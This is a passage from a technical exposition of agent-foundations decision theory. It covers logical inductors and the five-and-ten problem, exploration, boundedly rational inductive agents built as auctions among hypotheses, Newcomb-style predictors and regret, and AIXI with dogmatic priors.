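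Logical inductors can also predict data. One adds symbols $b_1, b_2, \dots$ that the axioms do not mention, and reads $b_i$ as "the $i$th bit is 1". Let $P_\infty$ be the limit of the prices, which always exists, and $M$ Solomonoff's universal mixture. Then some constant $C > 0$ satisfies

$$P_\infty(x) \geq C\, M(x)$$

for every finite string $x$. This is dominance again, so on 0, 1, 0, 1, ... or any other sequence, $P_\infty$ loses at most $\ln(1/C)$ more than $M$. No constant works in the other direction. $P_\infty$ gives positive probability to the set of all consistent ways of completing the Peano axioms, and $M$ gives this set probability zero.

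### Partial knowledge and distant guarantees

A trader can bet on just a few sentences, whereas a hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture must give a probability to everything that might happen. For example, a trader might buy whichever of "$\phi$" and "not not $\phi$" is cheaper and sell the other, without estimating how likely $\phi$ is to be true. A trader's wealth serves the same role as a hypothesis's weight, as it does among Kelly bettors, but a trader can earn it by exploiting a single relationship between sentences. The inductor can therefore learn from many theories that each describe only part of the world.

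The theorems are general, but they constrain only the long run. If all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 are set to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because one bad day can't give a trader unlimited profits. The same holds for any finite number of days. The theorems don't give a useful bound on how long learning takes, and the algorithm must simulate an ever larger number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In 2026, researchers suggested weakening the criterion so that only traders with short programs must be unable to exploit the market, hoping to find a version that one could approximate.

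### Five dollars or ten

A logical inductor has beliefs about what its own program will do, so an agent might use these beliefs to choose its actions. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows how this can fail even in a trivial decision.

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take either five dollars or ten. Its utility $U$ is the amount it takes divided by ten, so five dollars are worth 0.5 and ten are worth 1. On day $n$ the agent follows this rule, where $A$ is its action:

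$$A = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U \mid A = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U \mid A = 10), \\ 10 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With some logical inductors, the agent takes five dollars every time. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth and bets that taking ten would give a utility of 0 and taking five would give 0.5. The agent therefore takes five. The trader's bet about five was correct, and its bet about ten has no effect because the condition was false. It loses nothing, so it can make the same bets the next day. Other traders make more accurate predictions but lack the money to move the price.

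This is the problem of lever B again, except that here the agent's own code and the rule for its utility determine the answer. The inductor learns a connection between taking ten dollars and getting a utility of 1, in that the price of "$A = 10$ and $U = 1$" approaches the price of "$A = 10$". But if the agent never takes ten, both prices approach zero, and their ratio, which is the probability of $U = 1$ given $A = 10$, can be anything. For example, prices of 0.00001 and 0.001 differ by less than a thousandth but give a conditional probability of only 0.01.

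Agents that search for proofs can make a similar mistake. Such an agent might prove "if I take ten, I get nothing" and therefore take five. The statement is then true, but only because the agent doesn't take ten.

The agent in this example doesn't need experiments if the prices always obey propositional logic exactly and give probability 1 to everything already proved, because it can then use the proven fact that ten dollars are worth 1. This remedy doesn't help an agent that can't prove what an action will lead to and has to learn it from experience.

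Research from 2026 offers a different reading of the failure. Which traders start out rich depends on the order in which the algorithm lists them, and every order satisfies the criterion. One could therefore treat the order as part of the agent's character and say that an agent that always takes five dollars prefers five, and would have a different preference under a different order. But the agent is programmed to compare expected utilities, and by that standard it is making a mistake. It also never sees a prediction fail in a way that could lead it to change.

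### Exploring by predicting oneself

The usual remedy is to take every action occasionally. An agent with a logical inductor can do this without a source of random numbers. Garrabrant has described several small algorithms that use predictions of their own output. The simplest goes left if the inductor gives "I will go left" a probability below 1/2, and right otherwise. If the inductor gave a left turn a high probability, the algorithm would turn right. As with the sentence $\chi_n$, the probability converges to 1/2. Replacing 1/2 with another number $p$ gives an algorithm whose choices no efficient trader can distinguish from going left at random with probability $p$.

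The turns may look less random than coin flips, since the algorithm could go left many thousands of times in a row. The guarantee is only that the fraction of left turns comes arbitrarily close to $p$ again and again, and that the same is true on any subset of rounds that is easy to compute.

For the five-and-ten problem, Garrabrant adds two clauses to the start of the agent's rule. If the agent gives "I will take five" a probability below $\varepsilon$, it takes five, and likewise for ten. Otherwise it compares expected utilities as before. An agent that always took five would give ten a probability below $\varepsilon$, and would then take ten. The rich trader's bet would then count, and the trader would lose money each time. The agent therefore learns to take ten in all but a fraction of about $\varepsilon$ of the rounds.

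Chen and colleagues' decision markets need random choices for much the same reason, and exploration has the same drawback if some actions are disastrous.

If $\varepsilon$ shrinks over time, for example as $1/n$ on day $n$, a trader can prevent the agent from exploring on days 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on by keeping the probability of ten just above $1/n$ on those days. The trader overpays for shares that turn out worthless, but its total loss is finite because it is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + .... Other traders can then keep the agent's expectations about ten wrong on those days. The fraction of rounds in which an agent explores can still shrink to zero if the agent explores infinitely often on every subset of days that is quick to compute.

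Another of the small algorithms calculates how likely it is to have taken each action, given that it won, and then acts with those probabilities instead of comparing actions. Suppose going left always wins and going right wins half the time. If the algorithm assigns probability 1/2 to going left, then the probability that it went left, given a win, is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. Going left with probability 2/3 makes the original 1/2 wrong, and repeating the calculation from 2/3 gives 4/5, then 8/9. The algorithm's prediction matches its behaviour only if it always goes left or always goes right. Exploration rules out always going right, so this algorithm ends up behaving like the one that compares expected results.

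### Exploratory choices and ordinary choices

According to Garrabrant, the greater difficulty with exploration is that an agent can take an action either because it expects the action to be best or because the exploration clause requires it. The action may have different results in the two cases, especially if someone is trying to predict the agent.

In one of his examples, the agent receives the money it takes, plus a reward proportional to the probability that its own inductor gave to its taking five. Let the full reward be 100 dollars and $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. An agent that almost always takes five and one that almost always takes ten then receive these amounts:

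| Usual choice | Probability of five | Payoff from five | Payoff from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| Ten | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

In both rows, taking ten earns five dollars more than taking five. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so an exploratory choice doesn't change the probability that the reward depends on. The agent learns that ten is better and almost always takes it. It then earns about 11 dollars a round, while an agent that usually took five would earn about 104.

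The example resembles *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor gives people a large sum only if it expects them to turn down a small one. Someone who treats a choice as an intervention could defend the agent, because ten dollars are better than five once the probability is fixed. But the agent's policy determines that probability, and exploration tests only individual departures from the policy.

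The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. Suppose both begin by cooperating. The opponent can't predict the agent's exploratory defections, so it cooperates in those rounds, and the agent gets more reward than it would by cooperating. The agent learns to defect more often, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up defecting. If the opponent could foresee the exploratory defections, it would defect in those rounds, and the agent would learn that defecting brings less reward than cooperating.

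*Two Major Obstacles* concludes that more exploration would not solve the problem, because the agent needs to know how the world would respond if the agent usually acted differently. Oesterheld and colleagues instead describe bounded agents that need no beliefs about actions they don't take.

### Choosing before knowing

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the predictor foresees every exploratory step. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip before choosing between five and ten dollars, but the predictor doesn't see the result. After heads, the agent receives an extra 100 dollars if the predictor expects it to take five after tails.

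After heads, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done after tails, so it takes ten. After tails, there is no reward for being predictable, so it also takes ten and earns 10 dollars either way. An agent that took ten after heads but five after tails would earn 110 dollars after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 57.50. Before seeing the coin, the agent would therefore want to commit to taking five after tails.

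People face similar choices when they keep secrets. If someone refuses to answer a question only when they have something to hide, the refusal shows that they are hiding something. It can therefore be worth refusing even when they have nothing to hide, so that a refusal reveals nothing.

A Bayesian agent can solve the coin problem by going back to its prior, in which heads and tails are equally likely, and choosing a plan for both cases. This approach is called *updateless decision theory*. Garrabrant knew of no way to combine it with logical uncertainty. A logical inductor changes its prices as it calculates, not by conditioning a fixed distribution on new data. Its early prices can be arbitrarily bad, so the agent has no reliable prior to return to.

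## Agents that auction each decision among hypotheses

The agent that takes five dollars forever has a false belief about the ten dollars it never takes. Oesterheld and colleagues propose *boundedly rational inductive agents*, or BRIAs, which need no beliefs about actions they never take. A BRIA judges a hypothesis only by the rewards it receives when it follows that hypothesis's recommendations. One way to build a BRIA is to auction each decision to the hypothesis with the highest credible promise of reward. The agent then follows one hypothesis at a time, instead of averaging them all as a Bayesian mixture does.

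### Promises and tests

In each round the agent sees a finite list of options, chooses one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The list can change from round to round and can depend on what the agent did before. The agent aims only for a high reward in the current round.

Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it, for example "take lever B and get 0.9". The agent also estimates the reward it is about to receive. Let $e_t$ be this estimate in round $t$, $r_t$ the reward the agent then gets, and $m_{i,t}$ the reward that hypothesis $i$ promises.

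A BRIA must not overestimate its rewards on average. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the quantity

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t)$$

must eventually stay below $\varepsilon$. This alone is easy to achieve, since an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates.

The other requirement concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's estimate. The agent may ignore such a hypothesis only a finite number of times, unless it has good evidence against it. The evidence comes from tests, which are rounds in which the agent takes the option that the hypothesis recommends. If $M_i$ is the set of tests of hypothesis $i$, the hypothesis's *record* after $T$ rounds is

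$$\sum_{t \in M_i,\; t \leq T} (r_t - m_{i,t}).$$

If hypothesis $i$ promises more than $e_t$ in infinitely many rounds, its record must fall towards minus infinity over those rounds. This requirement is also easy to meet alone, because no hypothesis can promise more than the estimate of an agent that always estimates 1. The two requirements are hard to meet together, because a hypothesis that keeps its promises forces the agent's estimates up to those promises, and the agent's average reward must then match its estimates.

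Oesterheld and colleagues show that without promises, an agent that follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most per test can prefer a worse hypothesis to a better one. Suppose the options are numbers, and the agent receives the number it picks. One hypothesis always picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the better hypothesis only when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and the worse one only when they are 0.6 and 0.9, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent prefers the worse one. Random testing would remove the bias, but any deterministic schedule of tests can coincide with some pattern in the problems. Promises solve this because a hypothesis can promise 0.4 when the options are low and 0.9 when they are high, so the agent compares each reward with what was available at the time.

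### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by giving a construction. Every hypothesis has an account of virtual money, which starts at zero. In round $n$:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent gets.
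4. Hypothesis $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$, whether it won or not.

No account can go below zero, because no hypothesis bids more than it has. The money in all the accounts together is the total allowance minus the total by which the agent has overestimated its rewards. Therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \;\leq\; \sum_{i} \frac{1}{i^2} \sum_{n=1}^{T} \frac{1}{n} \;\leq\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,(1 + \ln T).$$

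After a million rounds, the total overestimation is at most about 24. The average overestimation per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, which satisfies the first requirement.

For the requirement about tests, suppose that hypothesis $i$ promises more than the agent's estimate. Since the estimate is the highest bid, the hypothesis must have bid less than it promised, so it had less money than its promise, and therefore less than 1. Its money is its allowance plus its gains and losses as a winner. It never pays more than it promises, so its record is at most its money minus its allowance, which gives

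$$\text{record of } i \;<\; 1 - \frac{1}{i^2}\sum_{n} \frac{1}{n},$$

where the sum runs over the rounds so far. This sum grows without limit, so if the hypothesis is short of money again and again, its record on those occasions falls towards minus infinity.

Other allowances also work, as long as the total paid to each hypothesis grows without limit while the average amount paid out per round goes to zero. A hypothesis that loses through bad luck will then always receive enough to pay for another test.

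### The adversarial offer

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses and faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer in every round. In this problem, $a_0$ pays 1/2, and $a_1$ pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses $a_0$. Hypothesis 1 recommends $a_0$ and promises 1/2, while Hypothesis 2 recommends $a_1$ and promises 1.

All bids are zero in the first round. If hypothesis 1 wins the tie, it earns 1/2 without spending anything, and from then on it can always bid 1/2 and get it back. Hypothesis 2 gets a quarter of the allowance that hypothesis 1 gets. It has 0.52 by round 5, bids all of it and wins. The agent takes $a_1$, which yields 0, so hypothesis 2 loses everything and must save more than 1/2 again.

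| Win of hypothesis 2 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate round | 5 | 34 | 249 | 1,840 | 13,600 | 100,000 | 741,000 |

Each wait is about 7.4 times as long as the one before. By round one million, hypothesis 2 has received about 3.6 units of allowance, enough for seven wins at a little over 1/2 each. The agent has taken $a_0$ in all the other rounds, so its average reward is 0.499997.

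Hypothesis 2 would have been right about $a_1$ whenever the agent took $a_0$, but it earns nothing for this because the agent pays only for rewards it receives. By the usual definition, this agent's regret is almost 1/2 per round, although no deterministic agent can earn more than 1/2.

The auction also solves the problem of the two levers, where A always gives a reward of 0.5 and B might give 0.9. A hypothesis can make a promise only about the option it recommends, so a wealthy hypothesis cannot keep the agent from trying B by predicting a low reward for it, as it could in a decision market. If hypothesis 1 promises 0.5 for A and hypothesis 2 promises 0.9 for B, hypothesis 2 wins round 5 with a bid of 0.52, receives 0.9, and from then on has enough wealth to bid its full promise. The auction solves the five-and-ten problem in the same way.

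Like Exp4, a BRIA observes only the results of its own actions, and its performance depends on the hypotheses it considers. Unlike Exp4, it need not randomize, and it lets hypotheses specialize. A hypothesis that is useful only for one rare kind of decision can promise 0 in all other rounds and keep its money. Traders in a logical inductor can also specialize, but testing them is less risky. As Oesterheld explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2023), an untried trader with a tiny budget hardly moves the price, whereas testing a hypothesis about actions means doing what it recommends. If the recommendation is disastrous, the agent suffers the consequences in every test.

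### How long the tests take

The proofs cover only long-run behavior, and with the allowance above, the wait can be extremely long. To outbid a reliable promise of 0.5, the fifth hypothesis on the list must save its allowance for about 150,000 rounds, and the tenth must save for about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds.

A larger allowance lets hypotheses win sooner but gives bad ones more money to lose. If hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$ instead, the tenth hypothesis can win after about 660 rounds, but the bound on total overestimation after a million rounds rises from 24 to about 3,300. The order of the list therefore matters in much the same way as the prior in a Bayesian mixture. However, wealth beyond 1 unit gives a hypothesis no more influence, because no promise exceeds 1.

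The agent also never stops testing bad hypotheses. Suppose it must state in each round how much it would pay for a contract that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads. It learns to answer 1/2 in almost all rounds, but it also gives every other price on its list infinitely often, so its prices don't converge, unlike a logical inductor's.

### Payoffs the agent learns to get

The auction needs little computation beyond running the hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes time of order $g(t)$ in round $t$, the agent takes time of order $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ can grow as slowly as we like. The agent adds hypotheses gradually, so it runs only finitely many in any round. It then picks the highest bid, without having to search for prices as a logical inductor does.

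A diagonal argument like Putnam's shows that the extra factor $q$ cannot be removed entirely. If the agent ran in time of order $g(t)$, some hypothesis in the class could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, and so would violate the criterion. The argument applies whenever the agent infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below 1.

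Oesterheld and colleagues then show that any BRIA must learn to do at least as well as an efficient program can guarantee. Suppose that in every round some option gives a reward of at least $L_t$, and that an efficient program can identify the option and calculate $L_t$. If a hypothesis recommends this option and promises $L_t$, the reward is never less than promised, so the agent's estimate can fall below $L_t$ only finitely often. In the long run, the agent's average reward is therefore at least the average of $L_t$. For instance, if the agent can always turn down a bad deal at no cost, nobody can keep extracting money from it at a positive average rate.

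The same reasoning covers bets on facts that the agent cannot calculate in time. Suppose that in round $t$ the agent can take a sure payment of $x_t$ or bet on the $2^t$-th binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises $x_t$ is always right, so the agent's estimate must be at least $x_t$ in all but finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits in its tests average 1/2, its record rises by an average of 0.01 per test, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at or above 0.49. The same is true for any other promise below 1/2.

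To earn as much as these estimates require, the agent must choose the bet when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and the sure payment when $x_t$ is above 1/2, except in a vanishing fraction of rounds. An agent following Bayesian decision theory should calculate the digit, but it can't do so if it lacks the time.

This result assumes that no method within the agent's computing limits can select, in advance, a set of rounds in which the digits have a different average. Otherwise the agent might test the bet mostly when the digit is 0. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi have this property. For truly random payoffs, such as lottery tickets with independent draws, this assumption is unnecessary, and a BRIA learns to earn, on average, at least the best lottery's expected value.

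These theorems describe total earnings and imply little about whether the estimates agree with each other. A logical inductor's prices for a sentence and its negation add up to one in the limit, while a BRIA only estimates the reward it is about to get, and those estimates may stay too low forever. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could make the estimates coherent. They also conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that explores at random or pseudo-randomly.

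### Cooperation in a one-shot game

When two BRIAs play a game against each other, each one's reward depends on what the other has learned to do, and the criterion permits many outcomes. A player's guaranteed reward is what it can secure with a fixed action, whatever the opponent does. Oesterheld and colleagues' *folk theorem* shows that if a pattern of joint play gives both players more than this on average, then for any choice of hypotheses to consider, there are BRIAs whose long-run play comes as close to that pattern as we like. Conversely, BRIAs that consider at least the simplest hypotheses get at least their guaranteed reward in the long run.

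In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, each player can guarantee 0.2 by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives each 0.6, so two BRIAs can cooperate almost always. Suppose both agents estimate 0.5 in every round. In a randomly chosen 90% of rounds, both cooperate and test nothing. In the other rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects. The tester then earns 0 by cooperating or 0.2 by defecting, so each hypothesis falls short of its promise by at least 0.3 per test. Each agent earns an average of at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 per round, which is more than it estimates. Both therefore satisfy the criterion.

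This cooperation does not depend on a threat of future punishment, because each agent considers only the current round. But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and in the example the two agents coordinate their tests by design. Those tests discredit a hypothesis that promises 0.6 for cooperating, even though cooperation earns exactly that in most rounds. This can happen because the criterion does not require the tests to resemble the other rounds.

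Two identical copies would also learn to cooperate without this arrangement, because they always make the same choice. Cooperation earns 0.6 and defection 0.2, so a hypothesis that promises 1 for defecting loses its money. Agents that differ slightly are harder to analyse. Oesterheld told Filan that a hypothesis might base its choice of when to defect on a detail the other agent ignores, such as one pixel in an image of a wall. One agent could then sometimes defect while the other cooperates, and cooperation would break down. In his experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. He did not know whether cooperation could arise without fine-tuning the two auctions to match.

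### Newcomb's problem

BRIAs also favor one side of an old dispute about how to make a decision that someone has already predicted. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take only a closed box B, or also take a transparent box A that contains \$1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in B if it expected the person to take only B, and has left B empty otherwise.

*Causal decision theory* treats the choice as an intervention. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, and taking both always brings \$1,000 more than taking only B, so one should take both. *Evidential decision theory* treats the choice as evidence. People who take only B usually find \$1 million there, so one should take only B.

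A BRIA that faces the problem repeatedly learns to take only B. If the predictor is right every time, a hypothesis that promises \$1,000,000 for taking only B delivers that amount, while one that promises \$1,001,000 for taking both boxes receives only \$1,000 and runs out of money. (To fit the theory, one divides all the amounts by 1,001,000.) The BRIA never calculates what the other choice would have paid.

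Causal decision theorists reject this as a standard of rationality. Critics ask them why they end up poorer, an objection known as "Why ain'cha rich?" and echoed in the dialogue *Newcomb University*. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational, and that once the boxes are filled, taking both gets the most money available.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, look for a case where this reply is not available because the causal decision theorist could walk away. A seller offers two boxes for \$1 each, and a buyer may take at most one. Yesterday, the seller put \$3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes contains money with probability 0.25, so on average it is worth \$0.75 and buying it loses \$0.25.

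A causal decision theorist buys anyway. At least one of the boxes contains money, so the buyer's probabilities for the two boxes add up to at least 1. One of them is therefore at least 1/2, and that box seems to be worth at least \$1.50. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a stage in which the seller offers, a day earlier, to cancel the sale for \$0.20. The buyer expects to lose \$0.25 the next day, so they pay. They lose money for certain, though they could have refused both offers and lost nothing. A BRIA that faced the original offer repeatedly would learn to decline, because declining guarantees no loss.

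It does less well if box B is also transparent. Suppose the predictor fills B only if it expects the agent to leave the \$1,000 behind even after seeing the million. Taking both boxes now guarantees the amount the agent sees in them, so by the theorem on guaranteed payoffs a BRIA learns to take both. A reliable predictor then leaves B empty, and the agent gets \$1,000 a round. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that evidential decision theory has the same difficulty. An agent following it would pay in advance to commit to taking only B, but would take both boxes once it had seen the contents. This is Garrabrant's problem of choosing before knowing, and the auction does not solve it.

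### Whether low regret is rational

Expert algorithms would handle these predictors by randomizing. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can almost always randomize in practice, because an opponent could predict the random draws only by knowing the exact state of the machine and of any camera or hardware noise it uses. But they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on the agent being able to randomize.

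They also argue that low regret can be the wrong goal even when the agent can randomize. Suppose an agent takes $a_1$ with probability $p$ and $a_2$ otherwise. The environment has access to $p$, but not to the draw, and sets the rewards to $1/4 + p/2$ for $a_1$ and $1/4 + 3p/4$ for $a_2$. The agent's expected reward is $1/4 + p/2 + p(1-p)/4$, and its regret against always taking $a_2$ is $p^2/4$. Both increase with $p$, so the agent minimizes its regret at $p = 0$, where its expected reward is also lowest.

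| Probability of $a_1$ | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An algorithm with low regret must learn to take $a_2$ almost always, which gives the lowest possible reward. Regret compares the agent's reward with the reward $a_2$ would have given at the same $p$, but an agent that always took $a_2$ would have a different $p$.

A causal decision theorist would not be persuaded by this example, because it is a form of Newcomb's problem and they already think that $a_2$ is the right choice. The adversarial offer gives a less partisan test of how well regret guides randomization. Suppose the agent takes $a_0$ with probability $p$, and the payoff of $a_1$ depends on a separate run of its program, with separate random draws. Its expected reward is then

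$$\frac{p}{2} + (1-p)\,p.$$

Regret is zero only at $p = 1/2$, where the agent earns 0.50, no more than it would by always taking $a_0$. At $p = 3/4$ it earns 0.56, but under the usual definition of regret, always taking $a_1$ would have earned 0.75, so its regret is 0.19. Randomizing can therefore help here, but an agent that minimizes regret would choose $p = 1/2$ instead of the best probability, $3/4$. A BRIA could learn to use $3/4$ if "take $a_0$ with probability 3/4" were one of its options, because that option would on average earn the 0.56 that a hypothesis promised for it.

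Even unpredictable draws do not protect an agent from a predictor that responds to the use of randomness. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the decision to toss a coin can be as predictable as any other. Their seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she expects the buyer to toss a coin. If the buyer does not randomize, she can profit even when she is right only 51% of the time, by putting between \$2.00 and \$2.04 in the box she expects the buyer to leave.

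A defender of regret could adopt something like policy regret, which would count always taking $a_1$ as the best policy in the table above. But this requires knowing how the environment would have responded to policies the agent never followed, and BRIAs were designed to avoid such questions. The objection to ordinary regret is strongest where an environment predicts the agent. Low regret remains a sensible goal in environments whose payoffs don't depend on the agent's choices or probabilities.

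### Decisions with later consequences

A BRIA maximizes only its next reward, so it can do badly when its choices affect later rounds. Against tit-for-tat, for example, a hypothesis that tracks the agent's last move can promise exactly the reward that defection will bring in the current round. Cooperation always brings a smaller reward in that round, so a BRIA with such a hypothesis learns to defect almost always, as exponential weights does.

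If a task has separate episodes, one can treat a plan for a whole episode as a single option. For a task that never restarts, Oesterheld suggested to Filan that hypotheses could promise the discounted sum of all future rewards and receive it as the rewards arrive. He had not analysed this in detail and expected complications. A hypothesis with a good plan for the next hundred steps must promise less at the start, because a bad hypothesis might win an auction halfway through and ruin the plan.

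*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a forum post that came from discussions with Sam Eisenstat, considers letting hypotheses buy a whole sequence of actions at once. If the owner of a sequence never has to sell, a hypothesis that starts out rich can buy very long sequences cheaply and use the steady income to keep better hypotheses out.

Requiring the owner to sell to anyone who offers more than the original price can also make the owner bid too little for a good action. Suppose an action leads to a coin flip on the second day and a reward on the third, which is 15 after heads and 5 after tails. The right to the reward is worth 10 at first. After heads, a rival (the "hyena") can buy it for slightly more than 10 and collect 15. After tails, nobody makes an offer and the owner receives 5. The owner's average return is only about 7.5, so it will bid no more than that, and the agent may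 choose a different action worth 8.

The owner could avoid this by making its bids depend on the coin, but it would then have to track many details that do not affect the action's expected value. The post also considers a separate prediction market to give the bidders accurate beliefs. Such a market would have to reward forecasts of things that matter for decisions. But if the market depended too closely on the agent's choices, it could again fail to learn about actions the agent never takes.

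## AIXI, which plans with a mixture of environments

A BRIA has no beliefs about actions it doesn't take, and it does badly when rewards come later. AIXI, an agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, instead forecasts the results of every possible course of action as far ahead as it plans, and takes the first step of the best one. Its forecasts come from a version of Solomonoff's universal mixture in which the hypotheses are environments.

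### Two steps of planning

The mixture $\xi$ includes every lower semicomputable environment $\nu$, with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and takes the actions as given. AIXI doesn't predict its own future actions but works them out, by assuming that it will always choose the best one. If it plans until step $m$, its action at step $t$ is

$$\arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \dots + r_m) \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}).$$

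The last sum weights each possible future by its probability under the mixture. The sums over $e$ average over what the environment might do, and the maxima pick the agent's best responses. These sums and maxima alternate in the order of events, so each action can depend on everything the agent will have seen by then.

For two steps, we can write the expected total reward as

$$\max_{a_1} \sum_{e_1} \xi(e_1 \mid a_1) \Big[ r_1 + \max_{a_2} \sum_{e_2} \xi(e_2 \mid a_1 e_1 a_2)\, r_2 \Big].$$

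The two levers provide an example with two actions and two environments. Lever A gives 0.5, and lever B gives either 0.9 (weight 0.25) or 0.1 (weight 0.75). The two first actions are worth

$$A:\quad 0.5 + \max(0.5,\ 0.3) = 1.0,$$

$$B:\quad 0.25\,[0.9 + \max(0.5,\ 0.9)] + 0.75\,[0.1 + \max(0.5,\ 0.1)] = 0.9.$$

After pulling B, the agent knows which environment it is in and can choose the better lever. Over two rounds, this raises the value of pulling B first from 0.8 to 0.9, still less than the 1.0 from pulling A twice. With $m$ rounds to play, pulling B first is worth $0.3 + 0.6(m-1)$ and always pulling A is worth $0.5m$, so B is the better first choice when there are at least four rounds. An agent that discounts each later reward by a constant factor tries B if the factor is above 2/3. AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for exploration, because it experiments when, given its prior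 and planning horizon, the expected gain in later reward exceeds the immediate loss.

### What Hutter proved

AIXI has the on-policy guarantees of any Bayesian mixture, and they hold in every computable environment. Its forecasts converge to the true probabilities, and its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value.

Two further results concern the quality of the actions. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), proves them for the policy that maximizes expected reward under any Bayesian mixture. First, this policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the environments:

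$$V^\pi_\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu.$$

A policy that did better somewhere and worse nowhere would have a higher average, but the Bayesian policy already has the highest.

The same equation limits how much a rival policy can gain in one environment by doing worse in another. Suppose a rival scores 0.01 lower than AIXI in an environment with a 20-bit program, and no lower in any other. It can score at most 0.00001 higher than AIXI in an environment with a 10-bit program, but up to 0.32 higher in one with a 25-bit program. AIXI's guarantee is therefore strongest in simple environments.

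The other result concerns *self-optimizing* policies, whose average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as the number of rounds grows. Hutter proves that if any policy has this property, so does the Bayesian policy. Let $V^*_\nu$ be the best achievable total reward in environment $\nu$, $V^\xi_\nu$ the Bayesian policy's total and $V^\pi_\nu$ that of some other policy $\pi$. Then

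$$w_\nu (V^*_\nu - V^\xi_\nu) \;\leq\; \sum_\rho w_\rho (V^*_\rho - V^\xi_\rho) \;\leq\; \sum_\rho w_\rho (V^*_\rho - V^\pi_\rho).$$

The first step holds because no term of the sum is negative, and the second because the Bayesian policy has the highest weighted average. If $\pi$ is self-optimizing, the right-hand side divided by the number of rounds goes to zero, so the left-hand side divided by the number of rounds must too.

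In the lever example, $\pi$ could pull B once and then stay with the better lever. This loses nothing if B is good and 0.4 if B is bad, so the right-hand side is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. If B is good, the Bayesian agent therefore loses at most 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 in total, however many rounds it plans for. It can lose exactly 1.2 when there are three rounds, because starting with either lever then gives the same expected reward, so the agent may pull A every time.

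The theorem also covers ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always return to any state it has left. But it doesn't apply to AIXI's own class. One computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the first action is $\alpha$ and 0 forever otherwise, and another does the reverse. No first action is right in both, so no policy is self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments.

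### Priors that block exploration

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much AIXI depends on its prior. They take any computable policy, such as "always pull A", and construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow it. The construction adds an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows the policy. After any deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

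$$\xi' = \tfrac12 \nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \xi.$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. While the agent pulls A, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same predictions, so $\nu$ stays a hundred times as probable as $\xi$. Pulling B leads to a reward of 0 forever if $\nu$ is true and to an average reward of at most 1 otherwise, so its expected average reward is at most 0.01/1.01, about 0.0099. AIXI therefore pulls A forever, no matter how far ahead it plans. It would pull B only if it expected less than about 0.01 from A.

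The prior $\xi'$ is still universal, since it gives every computable environment positive weight. The machine that produces it needs only about seven extra bits to run a program written for the original machine. Those bits add at most 4.9 units to the total logarithmic loss of Solomonoff's predictor. But the change of prior can make AIXI lose almost all its reward, because the data that would correct its beliefs come only from actions it never takes.

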